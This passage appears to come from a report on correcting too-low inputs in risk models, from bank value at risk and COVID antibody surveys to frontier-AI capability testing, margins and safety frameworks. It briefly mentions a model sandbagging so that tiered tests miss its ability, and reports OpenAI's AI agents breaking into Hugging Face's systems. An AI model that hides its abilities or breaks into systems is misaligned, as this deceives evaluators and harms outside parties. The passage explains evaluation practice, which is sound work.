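√(0.9 × 4² + 0.1 × 12²) = $5.4 million

The new forecast is $12.5 million, still less than half of what it should be. By then, after about five weeks, the bank will have had four or five exceptions on average. Comparing its forecasts with outcomes may therefore move the bank into the amber zone, but it will already have taken the losses.

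After the crisis, regulators added a second value-at-risk measure based on data from a stressed period. The Basel standard has since replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, for setting capital. The Basel Committee (2020) requires banks to calculate what their current portfolio would lose if markets behaved as they did in a period of stress. Insurers' hurricane models work similarly.

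With a normal distribution, one-day expected shortfall is about 2.34 standard deviations. Before the crisis, the bank in the example would therefore have calculated a shortfall of about $28 million instead of $9.4 million. The stress calculation also has to cover all market prices together, so it includes their tendency to fall at the same time in a crisis.

Some of the bank's current investments may not have existed in the last crisis. The bank therefore calculates the stressed loss from a smaller set of prices with a long history and scales it up:

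stressed loss = loss from the smaller set in the crisis × (current loss from all prices / current loss from the smaller set)

If the smaller set of prices gives a loss of $24 million in the crisis and $8 million today, and the full set gives a loss of $10 million today, the stressed loss is $24 million × 10/8, or $30 million.

This remedy needs price data that include a crisis. It would have done little to improve mortgage ratings in 2006, because the United States had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the Great Depression. It also overstates risk in calm periods by design. The bank in the example must hold three times as much capital as data from a calm year would require, which makes its trading less profitable.

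### Independent checks on bank models

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the harm from wrong or misused models. The agencies asked banks to have each model checked by people who had not built it and didn't stand to gain from its approval. These validators were to examine the model's assumptions and data, monitor its performance in use and compare its forecasts with outcomes. They needed enough authority to get a faulty model changed.

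A validator of the CDO ratings could have asked whether the default record covered a fall in house prices, and how the ratings would change at a correlation of 0.5 or 0.8. The specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 in 2006 had the skill to ask these questions but were not responsible for the ratings.

The guidance was not a law, but supervisors could criticise banks that fell short of it. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation as a principle but states that it is not enforceable guidance and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Banks are therefore less obliged to have their models independently validated. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with complex models may also need it.

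Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* (SR 26-2 is the Federal Reserve's name for the new guidance) still expects supervisors to check whether validators are independent enough. It also highlights risks common to several models, for example because they use the same economic scenario or supplier.

The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are novel and changing fast. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The agencies planned to ask for public comments on the subject. Newsroom America (2026) reports that in November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of advanced AI, and that the framework set no new expectations for banks.

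Validators need the model's data, code and past forecasts. A bank that buys a model from a supplier may not get all of these. Validators also need outcomes to compare with the forecasts, and for a new type of loan the outcomes may not be known for years.

### Antibody surveys and hidden infections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tests were scarce and many infected people had mild symptoms or none. Reported cases were therefore a minimum, just like the number of AI incidents in a public database. Health researchers could estimate the true number of infections by testing a sample of the population for antibodies, which most infections leave in the blood. AI incident databases lack a comparable method for estimating the true number of incidents.

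Spain ran one of the largest such surveys. Pollán and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain*, describe how researchers randomly selected almost 36,000 households and tested about 61,000 people between 27 April and 11 May 2020. In a rapid test, 5.0% had antibodies. Spain had about 47 million inhabitants and roughly 230,000 confirmed cases, so the multiplier was

(0.05 × 47 million) / 230,000 ≈ 10

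By this estimate, a town with 400 confirmed cases would have had about 4,000 infections. This is a rough guess because testing differed between places. *Seroprevalence of Antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 in 10 Sites in the United States* (Havers et al., 2020) found 6 to 24 infections for every confirmed case, depending on the site.

Correcting the case count also changes the estimated death rate. Suppose 100 people have died and there are 2,000 confirmed cases, which suggests a death rate of 5%. Multiplying the case count by 10 lowers the estimate to 0.5%, and multiplying it by 50 lowers it to 0.1%. A multiplier that is too high makes the disease look more widespread and less deadly than it is.

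This was one reason for the dispute over an early antibody survey. *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid et al., 2020) reports that 50 (1.5%) of the 3,330 people tested in early April were positive. After adjusting for sample make-up and test errors, Bendavid and colleagues estimated that 50 to 85 times as many people had been infected as the county had confirmed.

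Critics objected that false positives could explain most of the result. The test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be free of antibodies. That is a rate of 0.5%, but with so few samples the true rate could have been as high as 1.8%. The usual correction is

true share infected = (share positive − false positive rate) / (share of infected people the test detects − false positive rate)

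If 1.5% of people test positive, and the test detects 80% of infected people and has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the estimated share of people infected is (1.5 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or 1.3%. If the false positive rate is 1.5%, the estimate is zero. An error of one percentage point in that rate matters much less where many people have been infected. If 20% of people tested positive, it would lower the estimate only from 24.5% to 23.6%.

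The researchers had also recruited volunteers through Facebook, and people who had recently been ill had a good reason to sign up because tests were hard to get elsewhere. A revised version of the study used much more data on false positives and estimated that 2.8% of the county had been infected, with a range of 1.3% to 4.7%. The central estimate still implied a multiplier of about 54. Havers and colleagues found antibodies in only 1.0% of samples from the San Francisco Bay Area in late April, which suggests that the Santa Clara estimate was too high, but their figure was also uncertain, and the samples came from patients who were having blood tests for other reasons.

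Antibody surveys can also miss infections, because antibody levels fall over time. In Manaus, Brazil, Buss and colleagues (2021) found antibodies in 44% of blood donors in June 2020. After correcting for undetectable antibodies, they estimated that 66% of the population had been infected by June and 76% by October. A large second wave hit the city in early 2021. The correction may have been too large, or blood donors may not have represented the city, but a new variant and fading immunity could also explain the second wave.

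A reliable multiplier therefore requires a random sample, a test whose error rates researchers have measured in many people, and a case count for the same place and period. The multiplier also goes out of date. Havers and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 12 for the New York City area in late March 2020, when tests were scarce. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated a multiplier of 4 for the whole United States from February 2020 to September 2021. Someone who kept using 12 would have overestimated infections by a factor of about three.

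### Filling in late reports

Even cases that do get reported arrive late. A laboratory may need two days for a test and the health department another two to enter the result, so counts for the latest days always look too low. Nowcasting estimates what those counts will be once all the reports are in. As with unreported AI incidents, the correction is to divide the reported count by the share reported, but here the health department can calculate that share from its own past records.

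Suppose that on Friday the department counts the week's cases by test date. It knows what share of cases has usually been reported after one, two, three and four days.

| Day of test | Reported so far | Share usually reported by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| Tuesday | 84 | 70% | 120 |
| Wednesday | 66 | 50% | 132 |
| Thursday | 36 | 25% | 144 |

Reported cases fall by 60% from Monday to Thursday, but the estimated final counts rise by 44%. A department that relied on the reported counts might have relaxed its precautions while the epidemic was growing.

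The newest estimate is the least certain. If a holiday has slowed the laboratories and only 20% of Thursday's cases have arrived, the final count will be 180. If a new computer system has sped up reporting to 30%, the final count will be 120, and cases may already be falling. Statistical nowcasts therefore give a range, and they often assume that the number of infections changes smoothly from day to day so that one odd count doesn't distort the result. Insurers use similar methods to estimate claims for accidents that customers have not yet reported.

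To calculate the usual shares, the department needs the date of each test and the date its report arrived. A database that overwrites old totals loses this information.

Nowcasting only adds reports that will arrive eventually, so researchers also need a multiplier to account for infections that are never reported. With a multiplier of 10, Thursday's 144 cases correspond to 1,440 infections. The multiplier must be calculated from complete case counts. If researchers had calculated it when only half the cases had arrived, they would have got 20, and combining that with the nowcast would count the late reports twice.

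A nowcast can also overshoot. In December 2021, laboratories took weeks to sequence virus samples, so the CDC projected the latest trend forward to estimate how quickly the new Omicron variant was spreading. On 20 December, it estimated that Omicron had caused 73% of American infections in the week ending 18 December. About a week later, with more samples, it lowered that figure to 23%, which was below the first estimate's published range of about 34% to 95%. The agency was right that Omicron was growing fast, and within a few weeks the variant caused nearly all infections. But some antibody treatments worked poorly against Omicron and well against the older Delta variant, so a hospital that stopped using them because of the first estimate would have withheld a useful treatment from many patients.

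## Choosing a value when an input is known to be too low

An analyst who finds that an input is too low still has to choose a replacement. Suppose the 2% chance of success in the $10 million risk model comes from a test of an older AI system with a poor harness. The analyst now thinks the true chance is equally likely to be above or below 4%, with a 5% probability that it is above 12%.

At 4%, expected harm is $20 million, under the developer's limit of $50 million. At 12%, it is $60 million, and the developer can't release the system. The analyst could also refuse to enter a value until someone has tested the current system.

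### Best estimates, margins and withheld conclusions

A best estimate separates the facts from the decision about how much risk to accept. If an analyst raises every doubtful input without saying so and a regulator then adds a margin, they count the same doubt twice, and nobody can tell how cautious the result is. Analysts can also improve best estimates over time, because comparing them with outcomes will reveal whether they are consistently too low. A deliberately high value is harder to check this way because it is expected to exceed the outcome.

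The best estimate of expected harm here is not $20 million, however. The 4% is a median, and the true chance could lie much further above it than below. If the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is

4% × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(12 / 4) / 1.645 = 0.67

This comes to 5%, or $25 million of expected harm. There is also an 8.5% probability that the true chance of success is above the break-even value of 10%. A report that gives only the best estimate omits that probability.

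An 8.5% probability of exceeding the limit may be too high for a developer who has promised to stay under it. A safety margin lowers that probability. It can also cover errors that the analyst knows about but can't measure, such as weak elicitation, and developers can use one when they compare a score with a cut-off and have no estimate of harm to correct. But someone has to choose the margin's size, and a margin on a growing quantity eventually runs out. If time horizons double every 4 months, a threefold margin lasts 6.3 months (4 × log₂(3)) and a sixfold margin lasts 10.3 months.

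Some corrections are too uncertain to use. The correction factor for an 18-month-old time horizon could be anywhere from 6 to 73, so a corrected figure would depend mostly on assumptions, but readers could easily mistake it for a measurement. Withholding a conclusion in such a case is more honest and gives the developer a reason to pay for a new test.

While the test is pending, people either have access to the system or they don't. An organization that withholds a conclusion therefore needs a default until it reaches one. TEPCO asked for a three-year review of its tsunami estimate and kept using 6.1 metres during the review. OpenAI chose the opposite default in early August 2026, when it had no final finding on Astra but paused the work that did not meet its stricter security controls.

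How long to wait depends on the cost of delay. Suppose that releasing a system above the limit would do $100 million of damage, and that each month of delay loses $5 million in benefits. With an 8.5% chance that the system is above the limit, releasing it now has an expected cost of $8.5 million. It is worth waiting one month for a test that settles the question, but not two, unless the developer can add safeguards and release the system in the meantime.

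### The case for caution

People who favour a high value usually argue that the input is known to be too low, that missing a harm is worse than taking a needless precaution, and that a new test takes time. Together, these premises support acting as if the risk were higher than the best estimate until the test is done.

If an input is a correctly measured minimum, the true value can't be below it. The direction of the error is less certain when an input is outdated. For example, Astra refused far more forbidden requests than its predecessor, and forecasters expected more from AI in the wet-lab trial than it delivered. Knowing that an input is too low justifies raising the value from 2% to 4%. After that correction, the remaining error could go either way, so any further increase has to be justified by underestimating being more harmful than overestimating.

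That difference can be put into a formula. If missed harm costs *r* times as much as needless precaution, precaution is worthwhile when the probability that the system is over the limit exceeds

1 / (1 + *r*)

With *r* = 5, the threshold is 17%, so the 8.5% in the example isn't enough. With *r* = 100, the threshold is about 1%. The premise is therefore much stronger for an engineered epidemic than for invoice fraud. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make the argument for the extreme cases, where an incident could significantly harm humanity. They argue that developers can't wait to observe such harms before deciding how to prevent them, so they have to prepare before there is clear evidence that AI has the abilities needed to cause them. Even so, they give priority to risks for which they can foresee how the ability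 might arise, and leave more speculative ones to later research.

Needless precaution can also reduce safety. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits on Astra will stop some businesses and agencies from using it to fix their own security flaws. If attackers have another capable model and the defenders don't, the restriction could increase harm. A developer can reduce this risk by giving vetted defenders access, as OpenAI did with a small group of testers.

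How long a new test takes varies by field. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to a final finding. The wet-lab trial took eight weeks in the laboratory alone, and newer models had been released by the time the results came out. A biological risk assessment may therefore have to rely on a provisional value for a year, while a cyber assessment can often wait for the test.

Even if all three premises hold, a temporary precaution could become permanent, because every new model is untested at first. Developers can guard against this by specifying what evidence would end the precaution. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the EU code of practice, does so for biological weapons. Under the template, a developer presumes that a model is dangerous if it scores about as high on biology tests as models whose developers have already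 taken precautions, unless new evidence, such as a wet-lab study, indicates otherwise.

### Caution in every factor

An upper bound for one input can be sensible, but using one for every input can produce an absurd total. Suppose a risk model multiplies five independent factors, all equally uncertain and lognormal. The 95th percentile of each lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median on the log scale. Setting all five at that level moves the total up by 5 × 1.645 standard deviations of a single factor, but the standard deviation of the total is only √5 times that of a single factor. The result lies

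5 × 1.645 / √5 = 3.68

standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.99th percentile. The analyst wanted a value with a 1 in 20 chance of being too low and got one with a chance of about 1 in 8,500.

The size of the overshoot depends on whether the factors' errors are linked. In this table, each factor's 95th percentile is twice its median, so the stacked value is always 2⁵, or 32, times the median total.

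| Correlation between errors | Percentile of the stacked value | True 95th percentile of the total | Percentile to use for each factor instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99th | 4.7 × median | 77th |
| 0.5 | 98th | 15 × median | 90th |
| 1 | 95th | 32 × median | 95th |

If the median total is $10 million, the stacked value is $320 million. The true 95th percentile is $47 million, just under the $50 million limit, if the errors are independent, but $147 million if they are half correlated. The stacked value may not be much too high if all the factors come from one test score, but if they come from separate surveys, using it could lead a developer to hold back a system that is very probably safe.

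Stacking also corrects poorly for inputs that are too low. If the true median of each factor is twice the value the analyst entered, the value used as its 95th percentile is really its median, and the $320 million has an even chance of being too low. It is better to correct each input to a best estimate first, then calculate the distribution of the total, accounting for the links between the inputs, and apply one margin at the end so that everyone can see how much of the figure is caution.

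### Limits and rankings

An analyst needs an upper bound to show that a risk is under a limit, but a minimum estimate is enough to show that it is over. If minimum values for the inputs already put the risk at $55 million, which is over the limit, the developer can act without knowing whether the true figure is $60 million or $600 million.

Assessors can often rank precautions against the same attack without choosing a value for the understated input. Suppose that identity checks would keep out 40% of the groups, and a filter would stop 60% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If expected harm is $20 million, the checks prevent $8 million and the filter $12 million. If it is $60 million, the checks prevent $24 million and the filter $36 million. The filter is better in both cases because correcting the expected harm multiplies both figures by the same factor. This is one reason SaferAI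 and Jackson and colleagues consider current risk models better suited to comparisons than to decisions about limits.

The argument fails when the options address different risks. Suppose fraud has a best estimate of $8 million and an upper bound of $10 million, while sabotage, which few people have studied, has a best estimate of $2 million and an upper bound of $40 million. Ranking by upper bounds puts sabotage first mainly because the data are poor. That may justify funding a better study of sabotage, but it is a weak reason to move the whole budget for precautions. However, if the $2 million estimate is only a minimum, the ranking by best estimates is also unreliable until someone corrects that figure.

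Whether a precaution is worth its price also depends on the total harm it would prevent. A filter that costs $15 million a year is worth buying if it prevents $36 million of harm in that year, but not if it prevents only $12 million.

### Claude Opus 4 and Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in earlier models but concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 had the capability. METR's template lists two similar decisions from the same summer, OpenAI's on ChatGPT Agent and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

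These decisions reversed the burden of proof. Normally the safeguards apply only once a test shows that a model has reached a threshold, so a score that is only a lower bound on capability favours the developer. Under the precautionary approach, the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, so a weak test no longer helps.

The precaution cost Anthropic relatively little because it could still sell the model. The precaution's requirements also depended on how Anthropic defined the safeguards. Eight days before the release, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in a version that no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant danger came more from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards than from a few employees who might steal the model.

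The wet-lab trial later found that language models of that generation gave beginners no clear benefit, which is some evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping or improving these safeguards.

Anthropic reached a different compromise on AI that automates AI research, keeping its best estimate but taking one of the steps it associated with a worse result. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for future models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

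OpenAI published its warning about Astra much faster, on 7 August 2026, the day after it concluded from its tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra was Critical, which it then defined as being able to discover new security flaws and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without a human directing the individual steps.

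The precautions disrupted OpenAI's work considerably in the meantime. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strict isolation for all work with Astra, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Many training and evaluation jobs were still on hold on 18 August because their computing environments did not yet meet the new standard. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. It took these measures partly because of the doubt about Astra and partly in response to a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

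A precaution shouldn't be judged by whether the suspicion behind it was later confirmed, as it was in Astra's case. A developer who acts at a 10% probability of danger should expect nine out of ten precautions to prove unnecessary. If every "cannot rule out" later became a definite finding, that would suggest developers were waiting too long to speak up.

### Re-testing, elicitation and margins in current rules

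Early frameworks set fixed intervals for re-testing. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months or whenever there was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. It also called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the dangerous level. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval to six months and dropped the buffer.

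Anthropic's reasons were partly practical. It found that the three-month interval made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It finished one round three days late and believes the extra time improved the elicitation. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as picking the best of several answers. For the buffer, Anthropic had no reliable way to predict how much more a model could do after a sixfold increase.

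Frequent tests reduce one fault and can worsen another. Suppose a rushed test every three months finds 60% of a model's true time horizon, while a careful one every six months finds 90%. Just before the next test is due, the figure is too low by these factors:

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed test every 3 months | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Careful test every 6 months | 2.0 | 3.1 |

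The longer interval is slightly better at the slower pace of progress and slightly worse at the faster one. Anthropic's change was therefore defensible in 2024, but it becomes harder to justify as progress speeds up.

Current rules mostly rely on events, and only some of them add a deadline:

| Rule | When to reassess | Elicitation | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Risk report every 3–6 months, extra analysis for significantly more capable models | "Significant effort", no set method | No set size |
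| OpenAI (April 2025) | Before a frontier model's release and after unexpectedly large gains | Best available tools, a version that rarely refuses | No set size |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Regularly, and after exceptional gains | Tools and other aids that later systems are likely to have | Alert thresholds below the critical level |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Light tests during development, full assessment before release, six-monthly reports on the most capable models, with exceptions | State of the art | Required, no set size |
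| California's SB 53 | Framework review at least yearly, report with each new model | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework review at least yearly | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |

Anthropic's risk reports can be up to 30 days out of date when published, and the next one may follow six months later. A reader could therefore be relying on information that is seven months old. A quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 3.4 in that time. The extra analyses for significantly more capable models should close much of this gap, although Anthropic itself decides which models qualify. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes that Anthropic publishes its plans for future safeguards as goals rather than hard commitments. A margin gives time to prepare these safeguards, so it is less useful if they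 may not be ready when it runs out.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closest to tying the margin to the testing schedule, because they are meant to warn that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Shah and colleagues also give testers who attack a model's safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make.

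The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes furthest on elicitation and margins. METR's template shows how a developer could follow it by running light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each stage of later training, and before a model gets new tools. Anthropic gives a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute as an example of a baseline pace. At that pace, effective compute doubles in 3.8 months and reaches the old policy's fourfold increase in 7.6 months.

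The template also lets a developer test a model less thoroughly if it scores no higher than an earlier model considered safe. This saves effort, but a flaw in both models' tests carries over to the new assessment. If a poor harness held both models at 20%, the new one would qualify for less testing even if it could do far more with a better harness.

The EU code has some legal weight. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply with the AI Act without following the code, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. SB 53 lets developers set the content of the tests in their frameworks. It allows fines of up to $1 million if a large developer violates its framework, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

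*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how vague companies' safety frameworks were by grading twelve of them on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% for risk treatment, the category that includes commitments to keep monitoring models and compare the results with thresholds. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored 54% in that category and only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, its lowest score in the four categories.

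All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A developer that hasn't stated a limit can't set a margin for how far below it a test result has to be. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a model needs renewed attention even if it hasn't changed, because better harnesses and new attack methods keep appearing.

The grades measure companies' written commitments, not their practice, and a company may test more often than it promises. SaferAI did the grading, and the benchmark came from its own earlier work. The grades predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026, so they shouldn't be used to describe the current policy.

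### How much testing is proportionate

More frequent and thorough tests take money, staff time and computing power, and some require access to sensitive parts of a model. European law requires regulators to keep such burdens proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) translates this requirement into three conditions. A test must give the regulator useful information about the risk, there must be no less burdensome test that is equally informative, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Several of the researchers work at the European AI Office, which supervises developers under the AI Act, but they write in a personal capacity.

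One proposal is to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the results are unclear, the test is saturated or the risk looks high. Its example is a model that might help attackers find unknown flaws in public software. HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, points the model to the part of the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that it would. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

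An easy test can make failure much more informative. If a capable model would pass it 99% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 1%, compared with 9% for the test with a 90% pass rate described earlier. This assumes that the harness works and the model isn't hiding its ability. A model that always sandbags would fail the easy test and never reach the harder ones.

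Mougan and colleagues want the depth of testing to depend on the latest estimate of a model's risk and how much confidence that estimate deserves. This also creates a risk of circularity, because an estimate that is too low but looks reliable will justify a light test, which may then fail to correct it. Occasionally running a full test on a model that looks safe would help reveal such underestimates.

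Proportionality doesn't require regulators to accept weak evidence about a serious danger. Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, weighs considerably in favor of continuing the evaluation until the evaluators are confident enough in the estimate. The tiered approach probably helps small developers most, because the leading models already pass easy cyber tests and their developers will usually need the expensive ones anyway.

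### Which remedies from other fields suit AI

Many of the corrections used for floods, reactors, banks and epidemics depend on a record of outcomes, slowly changing conditions, or both. Rainfall estimates for the area west of San Antonio rose by 30% to 40% when NOAA replaced its 1961 atlas after 57 years. If the time horizon of the best AI models doubles every four months, it grows by 40% in about two months.

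| Remedy | What it needs | Use for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Searching older records and sediments | A process that stays the same for centuries | Very little |
| Comparing forecasts with losses | Frequent, measurable outcomes | Common fraud, not catastrophes |
| Recalculating with data from a crisis | A relevant past crisis | Only with invented scenarios |
| Surveying a random sample for hidden cases | Cases that a survey can detect | Incidents that victims can recognise |
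| Filling in late reports | Stable, dated reporting delays | Incident databases, if delays stay stable |
| Updating failure rates from tests | Many tests under similar conditions | Filters and other safeguards |
| Validation by independent staff | Access and expertise | Usable now |

Comparing forecasts with losses does not work for catastrophes because there are too few outcomes. A bank collects 250 outcomes in about a year. An organisation that made one AI risk forecast a month would need almost 21 years to collect as many, and it would have replaced its AI systems many times by then. The four-year cycle for upgrading reactor risk studies would also be too slow for AI. At the current pace, time horizons would double twelve times in four years, so a four-year-old estimate would be too low by a factor of 4,096.

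Jackson and colleagues add that engineers can usually specify in advance how a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but this is much harder for a general-purpose AI system used in unpredictable surroundings. They describe an adaptation of reactor methods that sorts AI risks into broad bands and records the assumptions, without deriving exact probabilities from past failures. Bands suit inputs that are known to be too low, because a correction needs further argument only if it moves the risk to a higher band, and those are the cases where a better measurement would matter.

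Surveys are promising even though there have been few AI disasters, because they can measure ordinary harm. A public agency could ask a random sample of companies, in confidence, about attacks and failures they had never reported. Dividing the number of reported cases by the survey-based estimate of all cases would give the share that are reported, which AI incident databases now lack. The survey would still miss cases where the victim never realised AI was involved.

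Reactor engineers' method of updating failure rates also works for parts of an AI system that testers can probe thousands of times, but only if old and new tests are comparable. Suppose a filter let through 4 of 1,000 attacks last spring and, after attackers found a new technique, lets through 5 of 100. Pooling the results gives 9 of 1,100, or 0.8%, although the filter now lets through 5% of attacks. Reactor engineers can give old tests of a pump a lot of weight because the pump wears slowly, but AI testers should discard old results as soon as attackers change their methods.
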